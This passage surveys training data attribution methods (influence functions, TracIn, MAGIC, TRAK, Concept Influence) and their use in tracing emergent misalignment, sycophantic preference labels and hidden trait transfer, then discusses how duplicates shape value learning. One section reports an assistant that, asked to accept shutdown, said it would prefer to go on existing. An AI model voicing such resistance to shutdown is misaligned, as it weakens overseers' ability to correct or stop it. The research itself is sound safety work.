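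The formula overestimates the effect of adding a copy. A third 10 would raise the mean by 0.8, to 6, but the formula predicts a rise of 0.96. For the removal of any one of the five numbers, it predicts exactly 80% of the true effect, so it still ranks the numbers correctly, which is all that many uses of attribution need.

### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes that θ* is the only minimum, that the loss curves upward in every direction, and that training continued until the gradient reached zero. Koh and Liang found that the formula's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, a simple model that meets all three assumptions. Large neural networks usually meet none of them. Many sets of parameters fit the data about equally well, and the starting point helps determine which one training finds. The loss is flat in some directions, where the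 formula would divide by zero, and curves downward in others, where the formula would predict that the parameters move the wrong way. Developers also stop training early, to save money or because further training would make the model worse on new data.

In practice, researchers make two repairs. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed in straight lines with the parameters, and which never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The formula becomes

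(1/n) ∇B · (G + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix. In the five-number example, damping of 1 would raise the curvature from 2 to 3 and shrink the prediction from −0.96 to −0.64.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that these repairs change what the formula estimates. Its target is no longer the retrained model but something they call the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the parameters of the finished model. The function gives the θ that minimises

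average of D(outputs at θ, outputs at θˢ) − (1/n)ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. D measures the distance between the old and new predictions, and for squared loss it is their squared difference. The second term rewards doing worse on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. The formula therefore estimates how the finished model would change if someone made it worse at z while disturbing as little else as possible, whereas the leave-one-out effect concerns a model that never saw z. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the strong claim that the repaired formula gives the first of these effects exactly.

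For the five numbers, with no damping, both questions have the same answer, m = 4. For neural networks the answers can differ widely. Bae and colleagues trained five networks on handwritten digits and, for each network, removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. The influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the new target, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch. With 20 removals per network the individual correlations are noisy, but the contrast is large and consistent.

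A different handling choice, such as another filter or copy count, would have changed the training run from the start, and Grosse and colleagues expect their estimates to miss cases where training reorganises much of the network. Influence functions of this kind also can't measure the effects of order, because they use only gradients taken at the finished model. Two identical documents get the same score even if one appeared in the first batch and the other in the last.

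### Curvature in a language model

For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇B over repeated rounds, then multiplying the result by each example's gradient. But according to Grosse and colleagues, this can take thousands of rounds for each behaviour, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Methods for language models instead replace the Hessian with something easier to invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes the main options.

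| Method | What replaces the Hessian | What it gives up | Passes over the data to fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, so all directions count equally | All information about curvature | None |
| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients | Accuracy, since these products track curvature only loosely | One |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer of the network | Links between layers, and links between a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs | One |
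| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions, with the curvature along each measured again | Links between layers, and between those directions | Two |

Gradient similarity scores an example by how closely its gradient matches the behaviour's, ignoring curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the example's gradient is (10, 1) while the behaviour's is (1, 1). The dot product is 10 + 1 = 11, and most of it comes from the first parameter. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 10/100 + 1/1 = 1.1, which comes mostly from the second. Without curvature, the score mostly reflects a direction in which the other examples would have kept the parameters from moving far.

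TrackStar, introduced in 2025, estimates which directions are common in the gradients and gives them less weight. It includes the gradients of the test questions in this estimate, so that features shared by all the questions don't dominate the scores.

K-FAC deals with each layer separately. A layer's gradient is the product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes these are independent, so it can summarise each in its own matrix. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table of curvature has 16 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 17 million between them. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and corrects the curvature along each one using actual gradients. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC was far faster than the repeated approximation and about as accurate, judged against the target that Bae and colleagues had identified. The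 correction may matter little for ranking, since Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked sentences almost identically.

Storing a full gradient for every document would also take too much space. Sindlinger and colleagues multiplied each gradient by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which produces a much shorter list of numbers and roughly preserves the products between gradients. They also scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few unusually large ones would not dominate the scores. After this scaling, the scores can rank documents but no longer predict how much the behaviour would change.

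Even after the curvature problem is solved, influence functions still require a gradient for every candidate document. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining. They tried two shortcuts. One was a keyword search that picked 10,000 passages for each question, at the risk of missing passages that share an idea with the question but few words. The other was to compress the gradients of many questions and process them together in one pass over the data. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, but that was only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some passages more influential than those they found.

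The researchers traced one answer in which an assistant, asked by a user to agree to a shutdown, said it would prefer to go on existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about church history or parliamentary politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a crew leaves the ship's computer behind and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the training data is predicted to multiply the probability of the answer by e, about 2.7. In the eight cases whose scores the researchers plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, so each answer seems to have drawn on a great many texts.

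The team applied influence functions only to pretrained models, although the answers came from an assistant that had gone through post-training. The results therefore concern how the model became able to give such an answer, not why the assistant chose it. The analysis also left out the attention layers, which let the model relate one token to another.

### Following the training path

Other methods go back through the training run itself, so they can take account of when each example appeared. The simplest is TracIn, from 2020. One training step on z lowers the loss on a test question by about η times the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds this up over all the steps that used z:

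TracIn score = sum of η × (gradient of test question · gradient of z)

The earlier rough estimate of effective weight adds up only the step sizes. TracIn multiplies each step size by how much that step helped with the question. In practice, it usually uses a few saved versions of the model and requires one gradient per example for each version.

TracIn ignores what later training does to the effect of an early step. SGD-influence, from 2019, includes it. The estimated effect of leaving z out of step t is

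η × (final gradient of test question) · (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) … (I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) × (gradient of z at step t)

Each bracket represents one later step that shrinks or redirects the original push. For the running average described earlier, every bracket equals 1 − s. SOURCE, a 2024 method, reduces the computation by dividing the training run into segments and treating the curvature as constant within each one.

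The formula above describes plain gradient descent, but AdamW, the usual training algorithm, also rescales every step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for AdamW and compares both versions' estimates with the effects of actually removing examples. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned at the lowest of three learning rates, the correlation with the true effects was 0.67 for the new version and 0.33 for the old one. At the highest learning rate, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.16. In tests on small image classifiers, errors were also larger for examples followed by more training steps. Methods of this kind are therefore least reliable for examples that a model saw early and at a high learning rate, which include much of the data in pretraining.

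MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, avoids most of these approximations. It computes the exact derivative of the behaviour with respect to every example's weight by working backwards through the training run. At each step it reloads the model's saved state and calculates how much each example in that batch contributed to the final result. The starting parameters and the order of the data stay fixed, so the result applies to one particular model, not an average over many retrainings. The only approximation left is using a straight line in place of a curve, as in the five-number example.

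The usual test removes many random subsets of the data, retrains the model each time, and correlates the predicted changes with the real ones. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom reported 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned without a random 1% of its data, while EK-FAC and another method, TRAK, did no better than chance. Their method takes three to five times as much computation as the original training for each question. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the backward calculation and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters, but a large pretraining run would require an enormous amount of computation.

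The newest accuracy figures come from Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. They tried to reduce the computation by running the backward calculation on blends of questions, then estimating each question's scores from the results. The table shows their test scores for 500 questions, using an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model.

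| Method | Backward runs | Images, 1% removed | Images, 5% removed | Text, 1% removed | Text, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL (the new method) | 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A fifth of the computation therefore gives about half the accuracy. The near-perfect text scores come from fine-tuning an already trained model on 2,048 short passages, so they don't show that the method would work as well for pretraining. MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and under many standard training recipes it doesn't. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the method can't attribute anything to the examples in those steps.

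### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels estimate the effects of examples more directly. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the behaviour of each, and fit a linear formula that predicts a model's behaviour based on which examples were in its training data. Each example's coefficient is its estimated effect on that behaviour. Each subset requires a full training run, which rules the method out for large models.

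The coefficient depends on how much of the data each subset keeps. Suppose either of two identical pages is enough to teach a fact. The leave-one-out effect of each page is then zero. If the subsets include each page half the time, adding one page matters only in the half of cases where the other is missing, so its coefficient is 0.5. If they include each page 90% of the time, the coefficient is 0.1.

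TRAK is designed to make similar predictions with much less computation. It computes scores from the compressed gradients of a few trained models, then averages the scores across models. With k models, N training examples and n questions, it needs k × (N + n) gradients, so ten models and a million examples take about ten million gradients, and extra questions add little. MAGIC needs less computation for a single question, but the amount grows with every question. In the tests by Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK and EK-FAC generally scored below 0.4.

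Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. If we add training examples one at a time and retrain the model after each, an example's Shapley value is the average change when we add it, taken over all possible orders. The model learns the fact from whichever of the two identical pages comes first, so each page gets a value of one half. The values of all the examples add up to the total effect of the dataset, which makes them suitable for sharing out credit or payment. However, they don't predict the effect of deleting just one page, which in this case is zero. Calculating them exactly requires a model for every possible subset of the examples, which means 32 models for five examples and over a million for twenty. Researchers can sample the orders at random, but in *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) consider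 Shapley values too computationally demanding even for small models.

### Tracing a trait instead of an answer

All these methods need a specific behaviour to explain, and researchers usually choose the model's loss on one answer. Why a model flatters people is a broader question, because flattery can take many forms. Examples that score highly for one flattering reply may do so only because they share its wording.

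Kowal and colleagues replace the answer with a trait. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to a direction v in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads or writes. Concept Influence takes the behaviour to be how far the activations a point in that direction on a test prompt:

Concept Influence score = ∇(v · a) · H⁻¹g

Only the first factor differs from the ordinary influence function, so the computation takes nearly the same time. For 1,000 training examples, it took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for the ordinary function.

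The team also derived two faster versions by dropping parts of the formula. If one ignores the curvature and the way the activations depend on the parameters, what remains is roughly

v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

This measures how much more of the trait the training answer contains than the model's own answer, and takes 142 seconds. Dropping the model's own answer as well reduces the time to 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the original. But an example then scores high even if the model already writes that way. When the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on data that was half misaligned, Concept Influence was the best of the four methods at finding examples whose removal made the model less "evil".

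Someone has to name the trait before influence functions can trace it to examples, as with the penalty that Liu and colleagues used against subliminal learning. The choice of method also affects which examples rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods and found little agreement between those based on gradients, internal activations and shared words.

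## What attribution methods can and cannot detect

An attribution method gives every training example a score, so it always produces a list of the most influential examples, whether or not the list is right. Researchers test the scores in bulk by removing or altering a set of examples, retraining to measure the effect, and checking whether the scores could have predicted it.

### Recovering examples that researchers removed

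Sindlinger and colleagues ran such a test on models built like GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, using up to 5.6 billion tokens of text. They chose properties that a model should learn from particular sentences, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself", and used a grammar parser to find sentences with those properties. For each property, they trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus with that property's sentences removed. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.

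They then scored about five million training sentences. Each sentence's score was its influence on the correct version of the test sentence ("The boy hurt himself") minus its influence on an incorrect version ("The boy hurt herself"). The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the removed property, using the best of three methods. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar tests and almost 0% on the facts.

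| Property removed | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Top ten with the property | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with words such as "few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Worse |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% | About equal |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% | Worse |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar words | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
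| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC was the best method on all four grammar tests, and TrackStar was the best on facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. The word-matching method, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. It found the reflexive sentences perfectly because they contain the same few words as the questions. It did poorly on facts partly because of the scoring rule. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels the words they share, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as high as one that mentions both France and Paris. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version.

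Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the property, but the model could still learn something useful from it. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two relevant things, and 19% named both. About 22% of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which look more like errors. They probably ranked highly because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. The researchers did not retrain without the unexpected sentences, so nobody knows how many of them mattered.

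The test is also easier than real use, because an investigator who wants to explain a model's answer often has no matching wrong version to subtract. For reflexives and words such as "anymore", ranking by the correct sentence alone was not enough. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between the full and filtered models may be due to chance. It is not clear that larger models make the task easier. The paper cites work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30% to 55% of cases.

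### Whether different methods agree

Another check, which needs no retraining, is to compare the rankings from several methods, which should be similar if the methods measure the same thing. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for every combination of model and dataset. Their 12 methods drew on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, and shared words.

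For each pair of methods, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents the other method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same source. When the sources differed, accuracy was at most 65%, except between word matching and the text-meaning models. The classifier learned the direction of the relationship separately for each test question, so two exactly opposite rankings would also have counted as predictable. This could explain why gradient similarity predicted the influence function's choices well even though their full rankings were barely correlated.

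In the cases that Schoenegger and Roth read, word matching often picked documents that shared a template, such as a standard instruction or an invented persona. Other methods tended to group documents by the kind of answer they contained, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when a model's knowledge ends. Because the methods disagreed, an audit's conclusion can depend on which one the auditor chose. Agreement would not prove that two methods are accurate, since methods of the same kind share the same approximations.

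### Which bad advice does the damage

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether all the bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model rated about 45% of the answers misaligned, compared with less than 5% before the fine-tuning.

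They used EK-FAC to estimate each example's influence on the difference between the model's misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, so that features common to all answers would cancel out. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each way of choosing the fifth. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made little difference.

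The repeated runs are important because a single pair could not have reliably shown a five-point drop. With 440 answers from one model and a rate of 45%, the standard error is 2.4 points even if the answers are independent, and the standard error of the difference between two models is 3.4 points. With 12 models on each side, the latter falls to about one point, before allowing for differences between training runs.

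The scores were informative across their whole range. When the team trained models on only a tenth of the examples, the highest-scoring tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth produced one about 20 points lower. But models trained only on low-scoring examples still became misaligned. Removing the top fifth probably achieved so little because the other 4,720 examples taught models much the same behavior.

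An example can be harmful without being influential. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, did poorly at identifying which advice caused the misalignment. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment. In a second experiment, half the advice was good and half was bad. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did, but filtering by EK-FAC scores changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard scores. Checking data for harmful content, by hand or with a classifier, is therefore not a substitute for measuring influence.

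Influence scores worked best for the model that produced them. Scores from Qwen and Llama also helped filter Olmo's data, but less effectively. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for careers and education. A curator therefore can't score a dataset once and expect the scores to work equally well for every later model.

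Paulo and colleagues could identify influential examples but could not explain what made them more influential. Advice with high influence scores tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, yet selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. Their method did not provide a rule that curators could apply to new data.

### Biased choices in preference data

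In preference data, both answers may be acceptable, and the fault lies in which one the rater chose. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence functions can find such faults. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworker data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second version, they flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers. They trained a reward model on each version, then estimated how much each comparison worsened the model's predictions on a set of trusted comparisons. The preferred answers in the trusted set were helpful and short for the length test, and helpful and objective for the sycophancy test.

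A flipped label had an 80% chance of scoring as more suspicious than an unflipped one in the length test, and a 71% chance in the sycophancy test. Guessing would give 50%, and other automatic scoring methods reached about 60%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro caught fewer flipped labels than the attribution method at the same rate of false alarms.

A 71% chance is less useful than it sounds when biased labels are rare. If the scores of flipped and unflipped labels follow bell curves of equal width, a curator who flagged the 625 most suspicious comparisons would catch only about 100 of the 625 or so flipped ones. Flagging 625 at random would catch about 26.

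The team also tried the method on the original labels. Human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. This is good evidence that the method finds real errors as well as planted ones. But 38 of the suspicious labels were right and the other 15 were ties, so reversing all 100 would have introduced almost as many errors as it fixed.

The result depends heavily on the trusted comparisons. Fifty were enough, but when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset, the detection figure fell to 62%. A set of short, helpful answers is useful only to someone who already suspects a bias towards length.

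A very high score may also mean that a comparison fits the trusted set too closely. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 5,000 comparisons by gradient similarity, divided them into thirds, and continued training two small models on each third. The lowest-scoring third made the models worse at predicting choices in a separate test set. The highest-scoring third helped at first, but then the models grew more certain about some comparisons and worse on many others. Only the middle third produced steady improvement.

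They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only the comparisons with middling scores. They reason that no small set of comparisons fully represents what people want, so a model may learn the set's peculiarities from examples that match it extremely well. Paulo and colleagues saw no such reversal at the top of their ranking, perhaps because they scored examples against the same behaviour they later measured.

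Scoring the 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so Zhang and colleagues developed a substitute that took five minutes. Models trained on the 50% to 64% of comparisons it selected generally did better than models trained on all of them. The selections varied from model to model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a comparison that helps one model may harm another.

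### Copies that hide each other

Duplicates are difficult for all these methods, because each copy is scored as if the others stay in the data. For the five numbers used earlier (1, 2, 3, 10 and 10), the influence formula gives each 10 a score of −0.96, so the two scores add up to −1.92. But removing both 10s lowers the mean from 5.2 to 2, a change of −3.2.

Exact leave-one-out effects don't solve the problem, since they are −1.2 each and add up to −2.4, while removing both 10s lowers the mean by 3.2. After the first removal, the mean is 4. The remaining 10 is now 6 above the mean instead of 4.8, and removing it leaves three numbers instead of four, so the second removal lowers the mean by 6/3 = 2.

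*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) defines masking, a term from statistics, as one outlier hiding the effect of another. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) notes that existing methods work poorly when there are several outliers, because of masking and also because of swamping, in which outliers make ordinary examples look influential.

If k of n examples are removed from a mean, their summed scores equal the true effect times 1 − k/n, which is 60% in this case. With 1,000 copies among a million numbers, the sum would be off by only 0.1%. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* found a similar pattern in experiments on real datasets, where summed scores tracked the effect of removing a whole group but usually underestimated it. The error can be much worse in a language model. If two pages each suffice to teach a fact, removing either one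 alone has no effect, so their scores sum to zero even if removing both would keep the model from learning the fact.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes influence functions as still inaccurate for sets of examples. It presents an exact method for finding the most influential set of a given size in some simple statistical models, where the effect of removing a set can be written as a ratio. The mean is one such case. The two 10s are 9.6 above the mean in total, and dividing that by the three numbers left gives 3.2, the amount the mean falls when the 10s are removed. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a language model. A curator can at least group near-duplicates before scoring them, then test the most suspicious groups by removing each one whole.

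### Order and missing documents

Standard influence scores ignore the order of training examples, so neither Sindlinger and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues could have attributed any effect to order. Sindlinger and colleagues left out methods that follow the training path, such as MAGIC and SOURCE, because they are hard to apply to many questions at once. Even path-following methods score an example at its actual place in the run, so they do not directly show what would have happened had it come earlier or later.

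Attribution methods cannot score documents that a filter rejected and the pipeline deleted. If a rejected document was kept, a researcher can estimate the effect of adding it by computing its gradient and reversing the sign in the removal formula. Saving a random sample of rejected pages, with a note of which rule each one failed, would make such an audit possible with few extra resources. The estimate would still be for a small addition to a model that has seen little text of that kind, so it could be badly wrong about the combined effect of a million pages in a missing dialect.

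Filtering out text on one subject can also change a model's answers on others. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported certain facts, the model trained on the remaining text correctly answered some questions that the model trained on the full text had got wrong. They suggest, for example, that a model trained without the text about Warsaw was less likely to confuse it with other capitals, and so could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. An auditor who measured the effect of the removed sentences only on questions about Poland would miss this improvement.

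### Habits spread over many labels

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55 times in 100 instead of 50, their bias toward length accounts for five of those choices. Nothing distinguishes those five from the other 50, and none of the 55 is wrong by itself, so a method that judges comparisons one at a time can't identify the five. Min and colleagues had an easier task because they introduced their bias by reversing choices that people had already made.

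A researcher can instead combine the scores of a group, such as all the comparisons that one rater judged or all those in which the longer answer won. Grouping by rater requires a record of who made each choice, and a researcher would only group by length if they already suspected that it matters. Uneven annotation effort is similarly hard to detect, because tired raters' errors can only stand out as a group if the dataset records when each person worked.

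Concept scores are useful when a trait takes many forms. Kowal and colleagues examined a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The ordinary influence function traced the answer mainly to training examples about topics such as legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced the "evil" trait to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

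They also tested these methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The fastest method, which only measures how strongly the trait appears in each example, selected the safest 5% of the conversations. A model trained on these reached the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. Both evil scores are very low, so the practical benefit may be small. In other experiments, this method sometimes failed completely when the training data bore little resemblance to the behaviour, such as mathematical mistakes that made a model "evil".

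Traits that spread through model-written data can be even harder to trace, because each example carries so little of the signal. An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to answer in German had no effect on their own. But adding 100,000 ordinary lists made the student answer in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name used in the teacher's lists. The same 5,000 lists would therefore need different attribution scores in the two datasets.

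### Retraining as the stronger test

The most convincing evidence comes from training models with and without the handling choice and comparing their behaviour. This measures the choice's influence directly, including the interactions that summed attribution scores leave out. Attribution scores can still save work by suggesting which comparison to run, since each route of influence calls for a different one.

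| Route | First set of models | Second set of models | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Copies as the web crawl left them | One copy of each page, plus new pages | Number of tokens |
| Order | Documents in the order of storage | Documents shuffled | Documents and learning-rate schedule |
| Filters | Pages that passed the filter | Some of these replaced with random rejected pages | Number of tokens |
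| Annotation effort | Labels from hurried raters | Labels from rested raters | Pairs of answers |
| Annotators' habits | Labels from one group of raters | Labels from another group | Pairs of answers and labels per pair |
| Model-written data | Answers from one model | Answers from another | Requests and screening rules |

Each set needs several models, because results vary from one training run to the next.

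Large training runs are expensive, so developers usually make such comparisons with small models, and the results can mislead them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues compared 23 versions of pretraining data that differed in sources, filtering and deduplication. They ranked the versions by training small models with identical settings, then again by training larger models, with up to a billion parameters, whose settings they tuned separately for each version, as a developer would for a real product. At the usual learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75.

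In one comparison, a small model did better when trained on the standard version of a corpus than on a more strictly deduplicated version. A slightly higher learning rate reversed the result. A developer might reasonably have chosen either rate.

A single training step shows how this can happen. It changes the loss on test text by roughly

−ηa + η²c/2

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training gradient matches the test gradient, and c measures the curvature of the test loss in the direction of the step. Suppose a is 3 and c is 20 for one dataset, while a is 2 and c is 4 for another. With η at 0.1, the first dataset lowers the loss more, by 0.20 compared with 0.18. With η at 0.15, the second does, by 0.255 compared with 0.225.

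Wang and colleagues recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. In their tests, this raised the correlation above 0.92 for all three types of small model. The remedy takes little compute and is well supported for choosing between datasets by test loss, at least for larger models of up to a billion parameters. They tested training that passes over the data once and left repeated passes and deliberately ordered data to future work, so the remedy is untested for some of the effects of copying and order.

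A short or gentle training trial may also be too weak to reveal an unexpected trait. For example, student models trained on only 1,000 number lists seldom showed their teacher's preference for a particular animal.

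## What handling choices mean for learning human values

Some researchers hope to build AI systems that infer what people value from what they write, choose and do, an approach called value learning, because goals written by hand tend to leave things out. The input is always data that somebody has handled, such as an archive, a set of ratings or a record of behaviour. To infer values from that data, a system has to assume something about how the data was produced. If that assumption leaves out the copying, filtering and labelling, the effects of those steps end up in the inferred values.

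### Ten texts about candour and tact

Suppose the question is how people weigh candour against tact when the two conflict. An archive holds ten texts on the subject. Eight favour candour and two favour tact, but six of the eight are copies of a single text. Let v be the probability that someone who writes about such a conflict sides with candour, and suppose that every value of v from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After a texts for candour and b for tact, the average estimate of v is

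(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

If every copy counts as a separate text, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. If the six copies count as one, the archive holds three texts for candour and two for tact, and the estimate is 4/7, or 0.57.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the estimate would still depend on how the learner treats copies. In an archive 100 times as large with the same pattern of copying, the two estimates are 0.80 and 0.60, each with an uncertainty of only about 0.01 or 0.02.

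In general, with D for the data and h for the way people handled them,

P(v given D) ∝ P(v) × sum over h of [P(h given v) × P(D given v and h)]

A learner that treats every document as a separate statement assigns all its probability to one h. The disagreement is over P(h given v). If people copied texts for reasons unrelated to their values, this term is the same for every v, and the extra copies carry no information about v. If they copied texts they agreed with, the term is larger for some v than for others, and the copies are evidence. The ten texts don't show which of these happened.

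Training a language model raises the same question, even though the model doesn't calculate like this. A model that has to predict which side a text from the archive takes minimises its loss by giving candour a probability of 0.8 if the copies stay in, and 0.6 if they don't.

### The case for removing the copies

Many handling choices have nothing to do with what anyone values. If an engineer buys more memory and deduplicates the corpus in fewer shards, that should not change an estimate of how much weight people give to candour. On this reading, handling is a confound, and a good learner removes its effects before drawing conclusions about values.

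*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a formal requirement for reward models. Adding an answer nearly identical to an existing one should not significantly change the scores the model learns. The requirement applies only when the recorded choices match people's true rates of preference. If the data are unrepresentative, the comparisons that come with an extra answer may contain new information, so the scores may reasonably change.

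Duplicate texts also give more influence to people who can publish in bulk. If a company posts one statement on 1,000 sites, all 1,000 copies represent the view of that one company.

One objection is that no unhandled archive exists to return to. Keeping one copy of everything is also a handling choice, and it gives a pamphlet that nobody read the same weight as an open letter that 1,000 people chose to repost. The best reply is to count people instead of texts. A company would then get one vote however many copies it made, and the letter would get 1,000. That seems right for estimating what a population values, but it requires knowing who made each copy and whether they meant to, which can't be determined from the text alone.

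### The case for treating copies as evidence

People copy out recipes for their relatives, keep some letters for forty years and throw others away, and spend an evening on a reply that matters to them. These choices are some of the best evidence of what people care about, and a learner that ignores them loses that evidence.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for using such evidence. They treat any human behaviour as a choice c from a set of options C, which may be implicit. A grounding function ψ translates each option into the outcome it stands for. If r is the value that the person places on outcomes, then

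P(c given r) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / sum of e^(β r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Switching off a robot, for example, is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on, so it is evidence that the person preferred the robot to stop. Jeon and colleagues were writing about robots, but the formula applies equally well to a curator who can copy a text or leave it alone.

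Suppose the curator puts either candour or tact first, and that an extra copy of a text praising candour is worth one unit more to her than no copy in the first case and one unit less in the second. With β = 1, the probability that she makes the copy is 73% if she puts candour first and 27% if she puts tact first. Each separate decision to copy therefore multiplies the odds that she puts candour first by e, about 2.7, and five separate decisions multiply them by about 148.

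If she made all five copies by running a script once, she made only one decision, and the factor is 2.7. If a program made the copies without giving her any choice, C has one member, so the top and bottom of the formula are equal. The probability is then 1 whatever she values, and the copies are no evidence of her values. They are also no evidence if β is zero because she copies texts without regard to their content. The two readings of the archive thus rest on different assumptions about C and β, which determine whether the six copies are strong evidence of her values or none.

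Copies can mislead a learner about what people value. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options a person chose from are implicit, a learner doesn't observe them and may guess them wrongly, which can make its inferences worse. The grounding, or what the learner takes a choice to mean, can be wrong too. People sometimes repost things to mock them, and a learner that read every repost as approval would conclude that they liked what they were mocking.

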